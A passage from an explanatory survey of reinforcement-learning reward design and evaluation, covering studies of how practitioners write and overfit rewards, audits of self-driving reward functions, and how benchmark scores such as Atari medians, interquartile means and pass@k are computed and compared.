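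| Quantum bits | Dense, one try | Mixed, one try | Dense, best of 100 | Mixed, best of 100 | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.32 | 5.29 | 5.32 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| 5 | 8.42 | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.06 | 8.01 |
| 6 | 12.07 | 11.50 | 11.38 | 10.97 | 10.64 |
| 7 | 16.79 | 16.15 | 15.49 | 14.99 | not known |
| 8 | 23.28 | 23.05 | 20.11 | 20.62 | not known |

Mixed training led to shorter circuits in every comparison except the best of 100 tries with eight quantum bits. The differences are small in absolute terms, but there wasn't much room for improvement. With five quantum bits and one try, the dense reward produced circuits that averaged 0.41 gates above the shortest possible average, and mixed training reduced this gap to 0.15.

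An agent can also get its first successes without a dense reward. Cossio and colleagues mention that Kremer and colleagues had already trained one on a similar circuit problem in 2024 with a sparse reward throughout, starting it on easy circuits and gradually making them harder.

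## Studies of people who design rewards

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92 per cent) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error: they trained an agent, looked at the result, changed the reward and trained again. Most judged a reward by watching the trained agent. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and seven because it had found a loophole.

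Large projects work in a similar way. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) collects what the teams behind several well-known agents wrote about their rewards. OpenAI's agent for the team battle game Dota learned from a weighted sum of many signals in the game. Experts on the game chose the weights, and the team later adjusted them a handful of times. When the team rewarded only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo at first earned reward mainly for progress around the track. It learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision, so the designers added a reward for overtaking.

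This kind of trial and error is a small, manual version of the outer search in the optimal reward problem. Designers usually test candidate rewards on only one kind of agent, so the reward they choose may suit only that kind.

### The same reward with a different agent

Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it beats some alternative with the designer's algorithm and settings but does worse than that alternative over a wider range of algorithms and settings. To measure this overfitting, they returned to Hungry-Thirsty, where the agent must drink before it can eat and fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

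The researchers chose each of the four rewards from nine values between −1 and 1. After removing reward functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, they had 5,196 left. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each, for 2,000 runs of 200 steps, and counted fitness over all of training. They repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.

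With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], performance depended heavily on the discount factor. Agents avoided hunger on about 94,000 of the 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but on only about 13,000 with 0.99. These figures come from a retest with 1,000 agents at each setting, so luck can't explain the gap. A likely reason is that optimistic starting values keep the agent exploring for much longer at 0.99, where an endless series of −1s is worth −100, than at 0.8, where it is worth −5.

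To see how common such reversals are, Booth and colleagues ranked the reward functions under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs of reward functions that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
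|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

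A tau of 0.07 means that a reward function that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 has about a 53.5 per cent chance of also beating it at 0.8, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from random ordering.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. An average over ten agents is rough, and where many reward functions work about equally well, their order depends on luck. The retests show that luck affected even the top places. The search had picked [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] as the best function at a discount factor of 0.8. In the retest at 0.8, it scored about 88,000, while [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at 0.99, scored about 107,000. That function also did about as well at 0.5 as the winner there.

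That function is fitness-based, so a plain translation of the task worked well at all three discount factors. It was less robust to the learning rate. When the rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25, the function scored about 54,000, compared with 77,000 for the best function the search found at that rate. In 16 of 18 such retests, the best function for a setting beat the leading functions from another setting, so overfitting does occur, but tau probably exaggerates it.

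Training neural networks takes longer, so the comparison of algorithms covers only 107 reward functions. These came from the experts in the second half of the study, and all of them stated the task correctly in easy layouts. PPO and A2C, a close relative of A3C, both did best with [0, 0, 1, 1], the simple fitness-based reward. Q-learning and DDQN, a refinement of DQN, did better with other functions. The Q-learning result fits with the search by Singh and colleagues, whose Q-learning agents did best with a reward that penalized thirst. One of the thousands of untested functions might still have suited PPO or A2C better.

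The largest gap between algorithms was for the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. In a million steps of training, DDQN agents avoided hunger on 232,055 steps and A2C agents on 107. In a retest with 30 agents per algorithm, the figures were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap remained but was only about half as large.

Overfitting matters most when researchers compare algorithms. If they tune the reward with their own algorithm and then run a rival on it, the rival is at a disadvantage. Similarly, when they remove one part of an algorithm to test its effect, performance may drop only because the reward was tuned to the complete version. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Sorg had already proposed this division, and fair comparison is a further argument for it.

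Rewards and settings also depend on each other outside Hungry-Thirsty. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They combined 100 values of one reward weight with 100 values of one setting, such as the discount factor, and found that the two interacted, though more strongly for some pairs than for others. They then searched for weights and settings together in four environments, which clearly beat the standard configuration in two and was competitive in the others.

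### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty. They had to train at least three agents and then submit their best combination. Each earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with the six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four grid.

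All the available algorithms could learn from the reward function [0, 0, 1, 1], so nobody needed to shape the reward. Even so, 97 per cent of the participants did. On average they tried about four reward functions.

The researchers then checked whether each submitted reward specified the task correctly. They calculated the best policy for it directly, without trial-and-error learning, and compared how much an agent ate under that policy with how much it ate under the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83 per cent) passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 (47 per cent) did. The corners change at random from one agent to the next, so the other 16 participants had submitted a reward that was wrong for part of the task. This is the most worrying result of the study, because a better learning algorithm would only find the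 wrong policy more reliably.

The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layout. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward each person had tried. They counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger with any of the three algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68 per cent) met this criterion. One person tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

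This figure is less reliable than the one for incorrect rewards. A difference of 20,000 is only four steps per run, and the averages, again taken over ten agents, can be off by more than that. Using three algorithms also gave each participant three chances to fail. When the researchers averaged over the algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46 per cent) had overfitted. The participants were paid for the best combination of reward and algorithm, so it was sensible to fit one to the other, and doing so becomes a mistake only if somebody later uses the reward with a different algorithm.

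### Why the agent keeps drinking

One participant, P25, explained that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both was worst. P25 turned this into the reward function

[−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]

in the usual order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. As a rating of the four situations, this is reasonable. But the best policy for it is to go to the water and drink forever.

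Suppose the food is nine moves from the water, as in the hardest layout of the small grid. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. If it sets out for the food instead, the chance that thirst holds off for all nine moves is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. Even then, the trip is a poor choice. Once at the food, the agent eats ten meals on average before it has to go back:

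| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry only | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Last meal, as thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Whole trip | 28 | | 2.35 |
| Drinking for the same time | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

The nine steps back to the water cancel out what the agent gained from its best nine meals. If thirst returns before the agent reaches the food, it loses reward on the walk back without having eaten. Drinking earns more than three times as much reward as the successful trip, although drinking has a fitness of zero. With [0, 0, 1, 1], the same trip would earn 10 and drinking would earn nothing.

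P25 had rated single situations without considering how long the agent would spend in each one. Booth and colleagues found this approach in 83 per cent of their transcripts, while only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. They consider this approach the main reason for the incorrect rewards. Such ratings only rank situations. Because the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, a mildly good situation that it can stay in for ever may be worth more than an excellent one that it can only reach by incurring penalties. Rewarding an agent for every move its bicycle makes towards the goal is the same kind of error.

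Another participant, P23, warned that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water" than look for food. Yet one of P23's own reward functions, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], includes such a reward. When the food is three moves away, the agent earns 10.85 on average from a successful trip and 8 from drinking for the same time. When the food is nine moves away, it earns 13.55 from the trip and 14 from drinking. The reward function is correct in the easy layout but narrowly fails in the hardest one, so a designer who watched only a few agents might never notice the problem.

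Booth and colleagues point out that they studied only one domain, where the true measure of performance is known. Their method would not apply to the many real tasks where finding that measure is a large part of the problem. Their definition of overfitting also treats a designer's trials as independent, although people tend to keep a reward and change one setting at a time.

A study using a single small world can show that trained people write incorrect rewards even when they have only four numbers to choose and a correct answer is available, but it can't provide an error rate for other tasks. There are many more ways to get a walking robot's reward wrong, but its designers usually have months instead of an hour, and they may know the task far better. Evidence about that kind of work has to come from rewards that researchers have published.

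### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of them in detail, usually with help from the people who had written them, and applied eight checks:

| Check | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless |
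| Order of preference | A drive that everyone would call worse has a higher return |
| Tolerance of risk | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would not accept |
| Loopholes | Trained agents repeatedly do something undesirable that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that people care about |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
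| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make agents perform better |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out the discount factor, the length of a time step or the rule for ending a run |

Failing any of the first four means that the reward function has a fault. The other four are warnings.

At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying in the centre of its lane, and one penalized every lane change, which would discourage the car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of these 13 were among the ten papers examined in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

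The second check compares the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. People would presumably prefer the parked car, but in seven of the nine papers for which Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns, the crash had the higher return.

One of the seven introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward function gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 for moving fully into the wrong lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. For a route of one kilometre at 60 km/h, the returns are as follows:

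| Drive | Progress | Speed | Wrong lane and damage | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crash penalty would have to be more than 500 points to reverse the order of the last two. The designers may never have noticed this order, because a crash still scores much worse than a successful drive, and a simulated car that is always sent out to drive never stays parked.

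The third check uses the break-even probability from the Continuity axiom. In a paper about crossing intersections, the agent lost 0.01 at each step of 0.2 seconds, lost 10 for a collision and earned 1 for getting across. A successful crossing was worth 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time ran out −1. The break-even probability p of a successful crossing satisfies

−1 = p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1)

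which gives p = 0.83. A car that crashed once for every five successful crossings, or about once every 110 metres, would therefore be as good as one that never moved. This was one of the two reward functions that had passed the second check. The other was the strictest of the nine, but it still favoured driving at a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

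One argument for mild penalties is that an agent crashes constantly when it starts learning, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Both would keep the definition of the task separate from the help the agent needs to learn it.

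All eight groups that described their design process had used trial and error. The researchers consider it legitimate for two purposes: tuning a separate shaping reward, and correcting the reward after an agent's behaviour reveals something new about what the task requires. It is harder to justify changing the statement of the task just because the current agent has difficulty with it.

Even careful designers can get a single reward term wrong. One natural way to reward progress is by the share of the route the car has covered. By this measure, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway averages 0.5, the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would much rather commute with the second service.

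The audit covered every relevant paper the researchers had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, not just unusually bad examples. However, the calculations cover only nine papers from one field, all now several years old, and one of them concerned a racing video game. The calculations also rely on assumptions about speed and route length, although the crash in CARLA outscores the parked car by so much that other reasonable values would hardly change the result. They show which behaviour the rewards scored higher, but the trained cars may have driven differently. Most of these papers judged their agents by other measures, and designers who tune a reward until the agent drives acceptably will remove the faults they can see.

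Others have found the checks hard to apply on a larger scale. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and considered it impractical to search by hand for every unwanted behaviour a reward might encourage. It called for automatic tests, perhaps starting with software that generates dangerous traffic situations.

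### Checking a reward against people's preferences

One way to automate part of the work is to ask people which drives they prefer and count how often the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, do this with Kendall's tau and call the result the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Suppose a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would reverse those two. The four options form six pairs, and the reward matches people's preferences on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

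In one test, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. With only the functions to look at, they chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. When they also saw each function's coefficient, which was based on an "expert" ranking, they were right 93 per cent of the time. That improvement is not very surprising, because the ranking came from the true fitness, so the participants were in effect seeing a summary of the answer. The low score without help is more informative, since it suggests that people find it hard to recognize a good reward as well as to write one.

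In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights from scratch for Lunar Lander. The preferences came from a person who had compared pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the returns of the clips. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20 per cent for the other group.

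These averages are very uncertain because the groups were so small. The standard error for the group without the coefficient was also 20 percentage points, which with five people is possible only if one person's reward led to a landing nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The coefficient didn't save much work either, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

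Language models now do much of this trial and error, as in Eureka and RDA. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 design choices for such systems on nine tasks, some taken from earlier methods and others proposed by the researchers. Only four clearly helped, all simple, such as summarizing the feedback for the model or keeping the best version of the agent from each training run. Many of the researchers' own ideas made no clear difference, so people's intuitions about improving rewards seem unreliable here too.

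Most practitioners rely on watching the agent, and the same researchers also examined this step. Two of them rated videos of trained robots. They agreed well on whether the robot had completed the task (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Their completion ratings matched the benchmark's score fairly closely on tabletop tasks (0.78), but much less closely for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). Some of what counts in those tasks, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm, is difficult to see in a video.

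## Benchmark analyses: which number is reported as the score

A single published benchmark score may summarize many thousands of episodes. The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard benchmark, contains about 60 Atari games. Researchers usually train an algorithm several times on each game, and each training run includes many episodes. They add up the rewards in each episode, then combine the totals across episodes, runs and games. Two groups that use the same rewards can disagree about which algorithm is better if they combine these totals differently.

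### When to measure

Suppose two agents, Quick and Steady, train for 5 million steps on the same game, where the best possible score is 100. The table gives their average scores during each million steps:

| Agent | 1st million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 40 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Steady | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 |

Which agent is better depends on the question:

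| Measure | Quick | Steady | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final level | 50 | 80 | How good is the agent when training stops? |
| Average during training | 62 | 48 | How well does it do while it learns? |
| Best level | 90 | 80 | How good is it at its peak? |
| Steps to reach 70 | 2 million | 4 million | How soon is it good enough? |
| Regret | 190 | 260 | How much does learning cost? |

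The final level matters most if the designer trains the agent first and uses it afterwards. But this number doesn't show earlier performance, so an agent could spend most of its training exploring, earn almost nothing, and still come first. It also doesn't show the trend, which here is that Quick is getting worse while Steady is still improving.

The average score during training, or the area under the learning curve, suits an agent that has to collect reward while it learns, like the agents in Hungry-Thirsty. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, call this the online view, in contrast to the policy optimization view, in which only the finished policy counts. The average doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so an agent with Quick's scores in reverse would also average 62.

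Reporting an agent's best score during training hides any later collapse. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the game Centipede. Sarsa(λ), an older algorithm used here with hand-designed features of the screen, reached a high score early and then collapsed. DQN's best score was much lower, but its performance was more stable. A designer who saves a copy of the agent at its peak may not care about the collapse, but the peak score is probably partly luck, so the saved copy needs to be tested again.

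The number of steps needed to reach a threshold depends heavily on the threshold. If the designer chooses 85 instead of 70, Steady never reaches it. Quick also gets full credit for reaching 70, even though it later fell back to 50.

Regret is the total gap between what the agent earned and what the best policy would have earned. Over K episodes,

regret(K) = the sum, for k = 1 to K, of (best expected return − expected return of the agent's policy in episode k)

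In the table, each million steps counts as one episode, so Quick's regret is 60 + 30 + 10 + 40 + 50 = 190. Regret is common in theoretical work, where the best return is known or can at least be defined. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the field's usual standards for an effective agent, along with settling on optimal behaviour and making few mistakes on the way. Total regret doesn't show whether an agent is still falling short of the best return. If both agents stayed at their final levels, Quick would lose another 50 per million steps and Steady only 20, so Steady would have the lower regret after about 2.3 million more steps.

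As a compromise for Atari, Machado and colleagues propose reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. An agent whose performance has collapsed gets a low score, and the four points roughly show the learning curve. Machado and colleagues also recommend measuring training length in frames rather than episodes. Better players survive longer in many games, so a fixed number of episodes gives the better agent more training data.

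### Training on one number and reporting another

Atari researchers commonly train agents on discounted rewards and judge them by the undiscounted total. According to Machado and colleagues, agents generally get higher undiscounted scores when they train on discounted rewards. One would expect this of bounded agents, given the work on optimal rewards.

Many of these agents also learn from clipped rewards. DQN's designers limited rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same learning settings would work in games with very different point values. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that such an agent receives the same learning signal from a reward of 1 as from a reward of 1,000. Without discounting, it would prefer ten rewards of 1 to one reward of 1,000, because the clipped totals are 10 and 1, even though the published scores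 would be 10 and 1,000.

An undiscounted score measures how many points the agent gets in a whole episode but, as with the maze robot, not how quickly it gets them. Castro recommends reporting the discount factors for training and evaluation separately, and using the same evaluation factor for every algorithm being compared.

### Repeated runs and luck

Repeating an episode provides new information only if the outcome can vary. The original Atari games always start the same way, and the same actions always have the same results. Machado and colleagues exploited this with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions to repeat, without interpreting the screen. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN. They then introduced "sticky actions", which give every action a 25 per cent chance of being replaced by the previous one.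 The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. The Brute's original score was a correct total of the rewards, but it measured how well the Brute had memorized one trajectory.

Chance also affects training itself, through the network's random starting parameters and the agent's random exploration. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with identical settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine those random choices. They then divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. That figure exaggerates how unusual the result is, because there are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided division has a probability of about 0.8 per cent. But a researcher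 who presented the groups as different algorithms could easily have published one as an improvement on the other. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep reinforcement learning papers in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer.

Differences in code had a large effect too. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. The best algorithm also varied by task. DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous movements, scored highest on HalfCheetah, while TRPO scored highest on a swimming robot task.

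Some papers reported only their best few runs. If half of an algorithm's runs score 100 and the other half score 50, the best of five runs scores 100 about 97 per cent of the time. The best score is a fair measure for a designer who can train five agents and keep the best, but it does not show that half the runs do badly, which matters to anyone who can train only one.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much luck affects scores across a whole benchmark, Atari 100k. The benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games, and most published results came from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on every game, then repeatedly drew smaller random sets of these runs to see what a researcher with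 less computing power might have reported.

The median score across games varied so much that a reliable estimate would take 50 to 100 runs. To test how easily researchers could detect a real improvement, the analysis also compared one algorithm with a hypothetical competitor whose scores were all higher by a fixed percentage. With medians, detecting a 25 per cent improvement took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10 per cent improvement took 100. Few groups have the computing resources for this, since even five runs per game on the full set of Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time.

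Agarwal and colleagues also found that inconsistent scoring had reversed a published ranking. The paper introducing an algorithm called CURL scored it by a method similar to reporting the best score during training, and ranked it above an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

### Combining different games

One game may award a few points and another hundreds of thousands, so researchers can't simply average the raw scores. The usual solution is the human-normalized score:

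(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

If random play earns 100 points, a human 1,100 and the agent 600, the agent's normalized score is 0.5. This score measures how far the agent has come from random play towards human play. The human score usually comes from the one professional games tester whom DQN's designers employed, so a normalized score above 1 does not mean the agent beats the best human players. The formula also exaggerates differences in games where the human barely beat random play. If random play earns 10 points and the human 12, an agent with 112 points gets a normalized score of 51.

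For example, suppose one algorithm, Uneven, has these normalized scores from one run on each of eight games:

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 20

Another algorithm, Even, scores 0.75 on all eight. There are several ways to compare them:

| Measure | Uneven | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.90 | 0.75 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.475 | 0.25 |

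Uneven is ahead only on the mean, and only because of one game. If its score of 20 in that game were 1, its mean would be 0.525. The mean reflects the total normalized score an algorithm earns, but not which games that score comes from. R2E's average lead over the experts' rewards had the same weakness.

The median shows how the algorithm does on a middling game, but most of the scores can change without changing the median. If Uneven scored 0 on its three worst games, its median would still be 0.60.

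Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. For Uneven, that leaves 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.55. If its three worst scores were all 0, the average would fall only to 0.50. The interquartile mean varies less from one set of runs to another than the median does, so it takes fewer runs to detect an improvement. It describes typical performance but hides very bad and very good results. If the score of 20 came from the first agent ever to solve a very hard game, the interquartile mean would leave out the most interesting result.

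The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, here 1. Scores above the target don't offset scores below it, so the gap is zero only when the algorithm reaches the target everywhere. None of these measures can replace a risk-sensitive objective if a single terrible run would be unacceptable.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest calculating how likely one algorithm is to beat another on a randomly chosen game. Even beats Uneven on five of the eight games, so the probability is 62.5 per cent. This probability measures how consistent an improvement is but not how large. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, many algorithms published as improvements had only a 50 to 70 per cent chance of beating the earlier algorithm. One had only a 40 to 50 per cent chance of beating the algorithm it was supposed to improve on.

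When a single number leaves out too much, researchers can plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score. On the full Atari benchmark, for example, an algorithm called IQN had more runs above twice the human level than another algorithm, Rainbow, but fewer runs above most lower levels.

### Current practice

Many researchers have adopted these recommendations. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages each run's return over the last tenth of training, then takes the interquartile mean across runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean with confidence intervals because a few extreme scores can make an agent's typical performance look better than it is. It tests agents on modified versions of Atari games and first averages the scores across each game's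 versions, so that games with more versions don't count for more.

The choice of games still matters, even with better averages. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, on different subsets of the Atari games and found that the ranking depended on the subset. Researchers used to tune their algorithms on one set of games and test them on another, but Castro finds that this has become less common. Castro would rather see results for each game, with an explanation of why an algorithm does well there, than another overall ranking.

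The length of training matters as much as the choice of games. The best algorithms after 200 million frames may not be the best after 100,000 steps, because more flexible models can need much more data before their flexibility helps. Researchers had often assumed that the ranking would stay the same, so they chose the best algorithms from the longer training as baselines for the shorter. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) compared seven algorithms on Atari 100k. Dueling, a simpler algorithm from 2016, had a median human-normalized score of 0.23, while none of the other six reached 0.10.

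The paper introducing DrQ, which builds on dueling, reported a gain of 82 per cent over DER, but Korkmaz calculates that DrQ's gain over dueling itself was only 11 per cent. Dueling also scored higher than a later reimplementation of DrQ. However, Korkmaz's case for dueling also depends on the measure. By mean score, dueling comes third, with 0.29 against 0.32 for the leader.

Using too few runs is still a source of error. *CRAX* (2026) introduces a fast simulator for agents that must respect safety limits, and trains every algorithm 20 times on eight tasks. With two runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean in each direction. This fell to 40 per cent with three runs and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three happened to be similar, so a narrow interval from a few runs can be misleading.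 Tuning also made a large difference. Changing one setting of PPO raised the reward of three algorithms on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them above a rival that had been ahead.

Implementations also still differ. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared three software libraries over five runs per game. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but in Chopper Command the libraries averaged 5,519, 6,057 and 841 points. Such gaps may come from a setting that Castro describes, which ends a training episode when the player loses a life in some libraries and when the whole game is over in others.

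*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) finds that which algorithm appears best depends on the measure, the data and the amount of tuning, and that the top three can change substantially even with 15 to 20 datasets. Tuning one algorithm more than its rivals makes a comparison unfair in the same way as tuning the reward to one algorithm.

### One success or consistent success

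Language-model agents usually either complete a task or fail, so their basic score is the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate depends on what researchers count as an attempt. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20, and never finishes the other 20 because the software crashes. Its success rate is 60 per cent if crashes count as failures and 75 per cent if they are excluded. *Rollout Cards* (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories and found that differences of this kind can materially change the score for the same behaviour.

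Small tests add more noise. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026), a model trained with the SURGE method averaged 54.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across four rounds of answers. Its 3.3-point lead over a comparison model is about one question out of 30 and could easily be luck. The model's lead on all nine mathematics benchmarks in the paper is better evidence than a lead on any one.

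If an agent can try a task several times, the success rate leads to two very different scores. The chance of at least one success in k tries is called pass@k, and the chance that all k tries succeed is called pass^k. If each try succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 5, pass@5 is 99.999 per cent and pass^5 is 59 per cent. Pass@k is the right measure if something, such as a proof checker, can reliably pick out the successful try, but it doesn't show how many failures come with each success. Pass^k is the right measure if nobody checks the results and each one has to be correct, though it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails once from one that fails every time.

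The two scores are this far apart only if failures are spread over all the tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also has a 90 per cent success rate, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 90 per cent. To tell these agents apart, researchers have to repeat each task. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, they can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. With five successes in six attempts and k = 4, five of the 15 possible sets contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33 per cent.

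Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used this method on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and had 18 models answer each question six times. Their strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. The last column of the table shows what this score would be if a model's errors fell at random:

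| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. All the models scored higher than the last column's figures because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

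These figures don't measure reliability in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. People answered the original question in each group correctly 91 per cent of the time, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people could answer. Part of the gap also comes from refusals, which count as failures. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5's strict score would be 67.4 per cent.

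### Action efficiency and time horizons

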